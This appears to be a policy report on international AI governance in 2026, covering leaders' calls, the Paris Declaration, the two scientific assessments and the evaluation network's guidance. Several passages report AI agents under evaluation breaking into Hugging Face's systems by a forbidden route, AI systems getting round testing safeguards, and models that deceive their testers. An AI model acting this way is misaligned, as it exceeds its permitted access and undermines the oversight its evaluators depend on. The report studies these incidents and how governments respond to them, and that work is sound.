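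### The September 2026 Call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, along with the president of the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not among them.

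*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) mentions recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In it, leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

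These requests would greatly improve the exchange of evidence if they were carried out. But the leaders did not say which of them would make testing mandatory by law, or when. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

Two days later, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic made similar requests at a high-level Security Council meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess advanced models. Bengio also spoke, and wanted a common definition of an AI incident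 and a shared way to report one.

More than 30 countries had signed the Call by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). Komaitis supports the Call's requests for testing, incident reporting and access to expertise, but has doubts about the proposed institution. He compares the problem to internet security. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries, companies and universities formed their own incident teams, and no single authority took over the response. In 1990, a forum called FIRST began to connect the teams so they could learn from each other's findings. Komaitis proposes the same approach for AI, with expertise built in many places, followed by agreement on standards that make an evaluation in London comparable with one in Nairobi.

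Komaitis acknowledges that the analogy is limited because AI is far more concentrated than the early internet, with a few companies controlling the most capable systems. A local team could investigate a worm on its own network, but a Nairobi institute cannot examine a closed model in depth unless the developer allows it. To help distributed experts get access, Komaitis proposes accrediting institutes that can handle sensitive systems securely. A central body might negotiate that access more effectively than thirty governments could separately, though it would have little leverage without the United States, where most of the developers are.

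### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France convened about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Some of them signed the "Paris Call", a declaration on AI safety and security (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Paris Call is separate from the 2025 Paris summit.

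The list of signatories changed within a day. An early version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies, as well as four civil society groups. The version of 10 November, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each:

- **States:** Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.
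- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are additions, while the Japanese company Sakana AI is no longer listed. The declaration remains open to others.

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google, Meta and all Chinese developers also did not sign. Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most important companies that signed, because they can supply evidence about some of the strongest models whether or not their government joins.

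The signatories made three main commitments: to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility for safety according to their role, and to share information and warnings about serious incidents.

The developers' part of the second commitment is more specific than most summit texts. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and set up ways to shut down model operations within their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown mechanisms resemble the off-switch that participants at Bletchley discussed but left for later summits, though they cannot shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories do acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

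The developers' promise to support independent evaluation is weaker. It applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so it may not require a company to give testers more access than it already does. The governments recognise a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, and commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

Under the third commitment, the signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. They agree only that it is worth exploring whether a new mechanism for doing this would help.

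### The promised repository

The most important passage for the exchange of evidence is in the first commitment. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can use. The repository could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. A government outside the Network could then consult the same published evidence as Britain or Japan without negotiating an agreement with either.

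A standard format would prevent some serious misunderstandings. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. One institute gives it a single attempt at each of many such tasks and reports a success rate of about 20%. Another gives it ten attempts at each task, counts a success if any of them works, and reports a rate of about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both have measured the same ability correctly, but a minister who sees only the headline figures might conclude that the second institute tested a far more dangerous model. If the format required institutes to state the number of attempts, the reason for the difference would be clear.

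The Canadian institute's guidance on disclosure could provide much of this form. The signatories would have to add rules for counting attempts and for describing the tools and computing power available to the model. They would also need to record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a reader who didn't know this could easily misinterpret results like those from Zero Energy.

The declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or say who decides what qualifies, so each contributor can presumably apply its own standard. A cautious company could withhold almost everything and still claim to be complying. The signatories could limit this by requiring at least a public entry for every completed evaluation, giving its purpose and the reason for any omissions, so that readers would know the test existed.

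If the "benchmarking tools" include the test questions, publishing them could also put those questions into models' training data, so the signatories may prefer to share only the software that runs the tests.

It is unclear whether anyone has started to build the repository. The declaration names no host, budget or opening date, and does not require anyone to report on progress. Less than four weeks had passed by early December, so it would be unfair to call the promise broken. But without a date, the signatories could still say in two years that the work is under way.

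CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has said that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The lack of enforcement does more damage to the exchange of evidence, because a signatory that publishes nothing faces no consequences. The missing limits matter less because governments can compare results without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

### Have the summits diluted safety?

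Critics argue that summit organisers widened the agenda to attract more countries, and that safety received less attention as a result. The number of governments endorsing each summit's main text has grown overall, though not steadily.

| Meeting | Governments behind the main text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
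| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, later 91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, more than 30 countries by October | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries | No | No | Yes |

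The pattern only partly supports the criticism. New Delhi had the longest list of endorsers, and its declaration gave technical bodies little to do. But Bletchley brought the United States and China together with 26 other countries and produced the scientific report, so a large and politically divided group can evidently agree on a useful task if it is narrow enough. The wider agenda seems to have done more harm than the larger number of countries, because officials in Paris and New Delhi had to fit frontier risks into texts that also covered growth, jobs and access.

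Widening the agenda also had advantages. A country with no AI developer of its own has more reason to attend a summit that covers its schools, hospitals and languages as well as other countries' models. A summit with this broader purpose produced the companies' promise to test models in under-represented languages, where there is a gap in the evidence. The mistake was to treat the wider subjects as a replacement for work on severe risks, when the summits could have covered both.

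### Why some promises led to results

The better argument for the summits is that they set deadlines and give technical bodies a mandate. An official who wants to create an institute can use a coming summit to get a decision from ministers, who want something to announce. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France all announced institutes at or just before a summit. Some might have created them anyway. Britain, for instance, already had a taskforce on frontier AI before Bletchley, so the summit may have affected the timing and prominence of its institute more than its existence.

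The promises that produced results usually had a person or organisation in charge and did not require every participant to act. Bengio could write the scientific report once Britain had commissioned it, even if some of the countries at Bletchley contributed little. The US government could convene the Network's first meeting even though the Seoul statement had not scheduled one. Companies could publish their safety frameworks without waiting for competitors, and missing the deadline would be embarrassing for them.

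Nobody was responsible for the eight ideas that participants at Bletchley postponed. South Korea and France, as the next hosts, could have taken them up, but neither of their summits agreed on a policy of mandatory testing or a presumption of danger. Almost three years after Bletchley, the leaders behind the September 2026 Call asked for mandatory testing before release, again relying on others to introduce it.

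A more pessimistic explanation for the new activity is that events forced it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically possible only in a crisis. The Call partly fits this view, because its signatories cited AI systems breaking into real networks as a reason to act. But the incidents led to two voluntary statements without American or Chinese support, so they did not create enough pressure for binding rules.

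The repository currently resembles the postponed ideas more than the scientific report, because it needs many contributors and has nobody in charge and no deadline. The signatories could correct much of this without a new treaty. One of their institutes could host a first version, and each signatory with completed evaluations could submit one in the common format before Geneva. The G20 in 2027 may provide another deadline, since Britain wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). A small repository with a few comparable results would be more useful to other governments than another declaration with 90 endorsements.

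## How do governments obtain a common scientific account of AI risk?

Governments rely on scientific assessments for an overall judgement of AI risk, which a repository of separate test results would not provide. Two such assessments now cover AI for governments worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Bletchley summit initiated, first appeared in 2024, and a United Nations panel published its first report in July 2026. Neither assessment includes its own tests of AI models, so both depend on what companies, national institutes and academics have made available.

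### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair the report, and he assembled a team to write it. For the February 2026 edition, he led more than 30 writers from universities, think tanks and private evaluators. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computing research institute. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

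Governments take part by each nominating one adviser to an Expert Advisory Panel. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the report by Bengio and colleagues. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) gives the total as "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct but easy to misread as more than 30 countries.

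Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so firms whose models the report discusses could comment before publication. No leading Chinese developer is listed, though two of the senior scientists work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

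The writers make the final decisions about the text. They adopt comments "where appropriate", and Bengio bears ultimate responsibility. A government that dislikes a finding can argue against it through its nominee but cannot remove it. The text doesn't bind governments either, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work, or even of individual contributors.

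When experts disagree, the writers describe the disagreement in the text. For example, they report that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others expect automation to reduce employment and wages. Their account of the process mentions no votes or minority statements, so readers often can't tell how many experts hold each view or whether a particular country's adviser objected.

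### Three editions and two updates

Britain's technology department, DSIT, published the interim report. Two full editions followed. Between them, the report's team issued two shorter "Key Updates" because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The team said it wanted to keep decision-makers informed until the next full edition, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

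| Edition | Experts | Who nominated advisers | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Risks of general-purpose AI |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The same, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

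The United States nominated an adviser for the earlier editions but not for the 2026 one. China, India, Brazil, Japan and the leading European states all stayed involved. American academics and companies still helped to write and review the text, so the loss of expertise was probably small. The political loss was larger, because other governments can no longer say that the US government helped to shape the report's description of the risks.

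### What a government learns from the 2026 edition

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, improved quickly during 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Governments can use this trend to estimate how soon agents might handle longer jobs, including harmful ones. They should also expect uneven performance, since the same agents could fail at tasks as simple as counting the objects in an image.

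In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. But a government doesn't need to know this before it acts, because it can run such an agent on its own systems and fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

The evidence showed no visible effect of AI on overall employment, but demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. A labour ministry that watched only the national unemployment rate would miss this decline.

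The paper also concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Within eight months, the UN panel published a brief on the same subject with a much more worried tone.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks emerges. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

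The report makes the uncertainty easier to work with, though it doesn't recommend which mistake governments should prefer. It separates risks with solid real-world evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from those known mainly from laboratory studies, modelling or theory. Each section lists gaps in the evidence. The report also presents four OECD scenarios for the period to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and a government can check whether a proposed policy makes sense in all of them.

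In a foreword to the report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentions "if-then" commitments as another response. A developer or government decides in advance that if a test finds a certain dangerous ability, a certain safeguard must follow. This avoids imposing the safeguard before there is evidence for it, while settling in advance how to respond when that evidence arrives.

A hypothetical calculation shows how an assessment can change a decision without recommending one. Suppose a fully effective safeguard costs 10 units and would prevent a harm costing 100. Experts think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the harm has a 30% chance of happening within a year. By the end of that year, everyone will know whether the danger was real.

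Acting now costs 10 units. A government that waits will buy the safeguard only if the danger proves real, so its expected cost is

0.2 × (0.3 × 100 + 10) = 8 units.

Waiting is slightly cheaper. But if a new assessment raises the estimated chance of real danger from 20% to above 25%, acting now becomes the better choice. The safeguard's price matters just as much. If it cost 1 unit instead of 10, the government should buy it at once even if the chance of danger were only about 4%. A government can therefore justify cheap measures even when experts cannot supply reliable probabilities, but it needs better evidence for expensive ones.

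Researchers also need to agree on which gaps to fill first. In April 2025, Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, who produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It builds on the January 2025 edition of the safety report and sorts the open technical problems into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Chinese and American researchers both contributed. The participants agreed on what deserves study, which is easier than agreeing on how large each risk is. No government promised to fund the work.

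### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 26 August 2025. Governments had agreed a year earlier to set up both, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. Like Bengio's team, the panel reviews existing research. The resolution limits it to non-military matters.

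Governments had less influence over who joined the UN panel than they do over who advises the safety report. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, taking government nominations into account, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China each have two. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, so having two American members does not mean the US government supports the panel.

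The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The members control their own text, because the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the contents of its first report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect each member to endorse every point. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, contributed money or other support.

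The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, through one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report appeared just before the Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026), a kind of advice the panel itself is not allowed to give.

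The Dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. Participants sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session, which covered opportunities, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights (United Nations (2026)). The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce rules, but it gives every government a regular opportunity to hear and question the panel's findings. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University, about a month before the Swiss summit.

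### Where the two assessments overlap

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers many subjects that Bengio's team leaves out or treats briefly, including education, agriculture, culture and children's rights. Some of its most useful findings concern people whom English-language tests overlook. The panel cites a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and described the intravenous antibiotics a patient had received as insecticides. The panel also found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Health and security ministries in countries where these languages are spoken therefore can't assume that safeguards tested in English will protect their citizens.

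Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, partly to complement the UN panel's work, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. But the panel's *Preliminary Report* also covers emerging risks, such as models that recognise tests, deceive their testers or help with cyberattacks. It describes the same evidence dilemma, citing the safety report as a source.

At least four of the panel's 40 members also contributed to the February edition: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran. When the two assessments agree about advanced AI, a government should therefore give that agreement somewhat less weight than agreement between two separate groups. The same applies to agreement between institutes that share test code.

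The overlap became clearer on 21 September 2026, when the panel published its first thematic brief. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

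The two groups defined "loss of control" differently, so this is less of a reversal of the February finding that current systems could not escape control than it sounds. Bengio's team reserved the term for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel used it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents could fit the UN panel's definition but not the Bengio team's, since people did stop them. The incident was still important new evidence, but an official who compared only the headlines would overestimate how much the science had changed in seven months. The two groups could prevent this by agreeing on a definition.

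### Can an assessment be neutral?

The brief also drew criticism for its choice of subject. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a company's failure as unexplained machine behavior. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They would start with the company's legal liability, which gives governments a reason to act that doesn't depend on disputed claims about catastrophe.

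On the company's part, the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It also discussed liability and the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. But it considered the way developers train agents a more serious concern. That judgement is defensible because poor network security does not explain why the agents pursued a forbidden route, and courts can hold a company liable whether or not its model was misaligned.

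Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to the brief's language. They quote a passage in which the panel wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. The logs show what the agents wrote and did, but establishing a motive takes further evidence. If the critics mean that the logs have no value, however, they go too far, because an agent's written plans can help investigators predict its next actions even if nobody knows what motive, if any, it had.

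Their complaint applies to any scientific assessment. The panel recommended no law, but by starting with this incident and describing it mainly as a training problem, it made technical remedies more prominent than legal ones. Governments should keep this in mind when they read a non-prescriptive report, and ask which other cases it could have used.

### How climate assessment differs

Politicians often ask for an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. Like the IPCC, the two AI assessments review existing research and leave policy to governments.

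IPCC member governments have much more control over the text that ministers read. At the end of each major assessment, their delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. This takes days of negotiation and can soften the language, but a government that has approved every sentence will find it hard to dispute the science in later climate talks.

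No government approves either AI assessment line by line. The writers can therefore publish quickly and include findings that a powerful state dislikes, such as findings about its own companies. The drawback is that any government can ignore the result. Line-by-line approval would be difficult to introduce now, because the United States has stopped nominating advisers to the safety report, and under a consensus rule a single government could block a sentence.

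Speed is an even better reason not to copy the IPCC, whose assessment cycles last roughly five to seven years. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued, a year-old figure would understate the current task length by a factor of between 3.3 and 8. After six years, the factor would exceed 1,000 even at the slower rate. The trend covers only some tasks and may not last, but an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would be too out of date to describe what AI can do.

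Even the current reports go out of date quickly. The evidence in the February 2026 edition of the safety report predates every model released that year. Thematic briefs and Key Updates deal with this better than a faster annual report would, because a small group can update one subject without revising the whole report.

Companies hold much of the data on AI, and this is the hardest difference from climate science to overcome. Climate scientists work largely with temperature records, satellite measurements and computer models from public institutions, which other scientists can reanalyse. By contrast, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some disclosure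 is compulsory, but the panel concludes that assurance of safety still depends largely on developers' goodwill.

A careful review can't correct for evidence its authors never see. If companies published only the tests in which their safeguards held, both assessments would be too optimistic. The bias could also run the other way, since Tucker and colleagues suspect that developers publicise startling behaviour because it makes their models seem powerful. Better procedures for writing and approving reports would not help with either problem. The panel's suggestions include giving trusted evaluators deeper access to models and collecting information about how models behave after release. New tests by national institutes can also supply evidence that companies did not select.

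### One assessment or several?

A single assessment would be easier for governments to use. A ministry with two AI specialists could read one report instead of comparing two that define basic terms differently. Politicians would find it harder to pick whichever text suited them. Experts would also save time, since so few people know the field well and some of them are already working on both reports. If governments wanted only one, the UN panel would have the stronger claim to represent the world, because all member states took part in creating it and its members come from every region.

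But the UN panel cannot replace the older International AI Safety Report on some of the most serious risks. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and it treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its remit to the extent that they concern the military. The safety report has no such limit and has a section on biological and chemical risks. Having both also means that governments would still have one assessment if Britain withdrew its support from the safety report or UN members declined to renew the panel.

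Two groups can also catch each other's mistakes, which is the main scientific argument for having both. Bengio's experience helped the UN panel publish within months, but when he leads both groups, governments can't be sure that a shared conclusion has been checked independently. A different chair for the next safety report would help the groups catch more mistakes and make their agreement more informative. The teams could also publish a short joint list of their disagreements, saying whether each comes from the evidence or from definitions.

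### Have the reports influenced any decisions?

Evidence that governments receive these reports is much easier to find than evidence that they act on them. Australia's industry department presents the safety report on its website, and ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but this doesn't show that a finding changed a rule, a budget or a decision about a model.

In September 2026, the UN panel released its brief on the same day that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The brief is unlikely to have prompted the Call, because 22 leaders could hardly have agreed on a text within hours of reading it. The summer's AI break-ins probably prompted both.

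California is the clearest example of how the safety report reached lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, cited the January 2025 safety report. Later that year, state legislators referred to the group's principles when they passed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The safety report thus reached lawmakers through local experts who had adapted it to a decision the state was about to make. Its separate effect is impossible to measure, because those experts drew on many other sources and legislators were already debating AI safety before the first full edition appeared.

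## How do national AI institutes cooperate, and what have they agreed?

Scientific assessments can compare test results only if the testers used similar methods. The Network's ten members have spent two years trying to agree on such methods. Their two main agreed texts, both from 2026, cover automated tests, which are simpler than the tests of AI agents that governments now need most.

### From Seoul to San Francisco and back

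The Network's founding document is the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (May 2024). In it, leaders suggested monitoring AI harms, setting up shared technical resources, and exchanging information and evaluations, but they committed to none of this and described the network itself only as a "shared ambition".

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November, and the United States became the first chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), the members chose four priorities: safety research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and global inclusion and information sharing. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative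 and reproducible. Few evaluators would object to these criteria, but the members still had to work out how to put them into practice.

The American hosts called the ten "initial" members, which suggested that others would follow, but two years later none had joined.

CSIS had advised the members to meet about every six months, and they have come close. Their directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of every member except Kenya as attending. Australia and Canada had led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content, and Singapore and Britain presented the latest joint test. The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, planned another meeting at the New Delhi summit in February, and gathered in Seoul in July 2026. They held the Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul meetings alongside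 large machine-learning conferences so that officials could talk to researchers and companies on the same trip.

### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The members agreed on the Network's current name in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. British ministers also linked the work to public trust, which they consider vital for AI adoption.

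The American account is more political. NIST writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits the centre with founding the Network.

Outside observers saw the new name as part of a wider move away from the word "safety". Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported the change a day before the British announcement, citing a draft that mentioned a "re-focus". The British and American institutes had already dropped the word. A NIST consortium of outside organisations dropped it a few months later, and The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, in line with President Trump's AI action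 plan. *Position*, a May 2026 paper on the limits of behavioural testing, notes a similar shift in the names of the summits, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It argues that although each change had its own cause, together they moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. The United States did stay out of the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but it hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network based its July 2026 guidance largely on an American draft. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* cites continued US membership as one sign that Washington and Europe still agree on some AI policies.

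The critics are right that the Network's focus has narrowed. In 2024 the members' priorities included safety research and information sharing, but the texts they agreed in 2026 deal only with how to run and report tests. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though this is an inference from the timing. If so, the other members accepted a new name and narrower aims to keep the help of the United States, where most leading developers are based. That was probably a reasonable trade, provided the Network still works on measuring severe risks.

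### Ten members and no powers

The Network is not based on a treaty and has no binding powers. Members can skip projects or ignore the agreed guidance, and developers do not have to answer the Network's questions. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that the Network was better understood as a group of separate bodies than as a single organization, because it had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. CSIS found that, by default, members either decided by consensus or chose individually whether to take part.

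In practice, a few members volunteer to lead each piece of work and others join if they can, so the Network can finish work without waiting for ten governments to approve every detail. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in the joint tests and found that this arrangement also gives the better-equipped institutes more influence over the methods.

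Membership does not give institutes shared access to unreleased models. Each institute relies on its own arrangements with developers, and CSIS warned that the law might prevent some institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. So if a company gives the British institute a model before release, the Kenyan institute learns nothing about it unless the British institute is willing and able to share its findings.

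The Network has published no budget or staff numbers. In San Francisco, its members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but governments and philanthropic funders had promised that money to outside researchers. The total seems to include only the first year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million programme.

The members' own employees do the Network's work alongside their national duties. In October 2024, CSIS estimated that most members had annual budgets of around $10 million and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Britain's budget was much larger, at about £50 million ($65 million). These figures are two years old, but they show why it mattered which member led the Network.

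Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025. In this role it leads the work on shared guidance but has no authority over the other members. Adan and colleagues had proposed a more durable arrangement, with a secretariat of permanent and rotating members and joint funding that could also help poorer members take part. Using a coordinator avoids the cost of a new organisation, but the Network's progress depends on one government continuing to pay for the staff.

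### What the members agreed in February 2026

On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, based largely on the San Diego discussions. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
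- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its usual performance;
- check the quality of their results even when resources are short;
- describe each evaluation separately in a report;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make test conditions realistic; and
- consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work less well in some of them.

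Most of this is ordinary good practice in experimental science, but it is valuable because ten public bodies have agreed to it. An official in any member country can now ask why a report gives a score without a margin of error, and point out that all ten consider one necessary. The requirement to describe each evaluation separately is also useful, because a developer could otherwise hide a worrying result in an average.

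The open questions are those on which the members or the companies they consulted could not agree. By July, individual members had published posts on three of these questions, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

| Open question in February 2026 | Member's post by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | None |
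| What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited? | France: first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then begin with light tests |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, with selective disclosure of dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems as well as models? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and combine fixed rules, judge models and human graders |

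The first question matters most for the dispute over the name. An evaluator who starts from a theory of harm might ask whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, then test for the abilities that attack requires. An evaluator without one might just run a public programming test. Participants in San Diego pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk. A security ministry, for example, can learn little from a high programming score until someone connects it to a possible attack. If the Network never settles this question, it could become very good at measuring abilities without establishing which ones are dangerous.

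### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, *Best Practice*, for the Seoul meeting in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or a judge model grades the answers, and is written for outside evaluators who use tests built by others. Much of it draws on NIST AI 800-2, a draft American guide to automated tests, but it gives more detailed advice on drawing out a model's abilities.

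An evaluator might want to know whether a new model answers graduate-level science questions better than an older one. The evaluator would follow the guidance's six main steps, and one rule from each illustrates how specific the guidance is.

1. Set the objective. The evaluator should define the ability in question precisely before running anything. Answering science questions is a different ability from planning an experiment, so a test of the first supports no claim about the second.
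2. Choose the test. For the most capable models, the evaluator should check that the test is not "saturated". If both models already answer 98% of the questions correctly, the test can no longer distinguish between them.
3. Design the protocol, meaning the full procedure for asking questions and scoring answers. Both models' answers must face the same scoring criteria and graders, although the prompts may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
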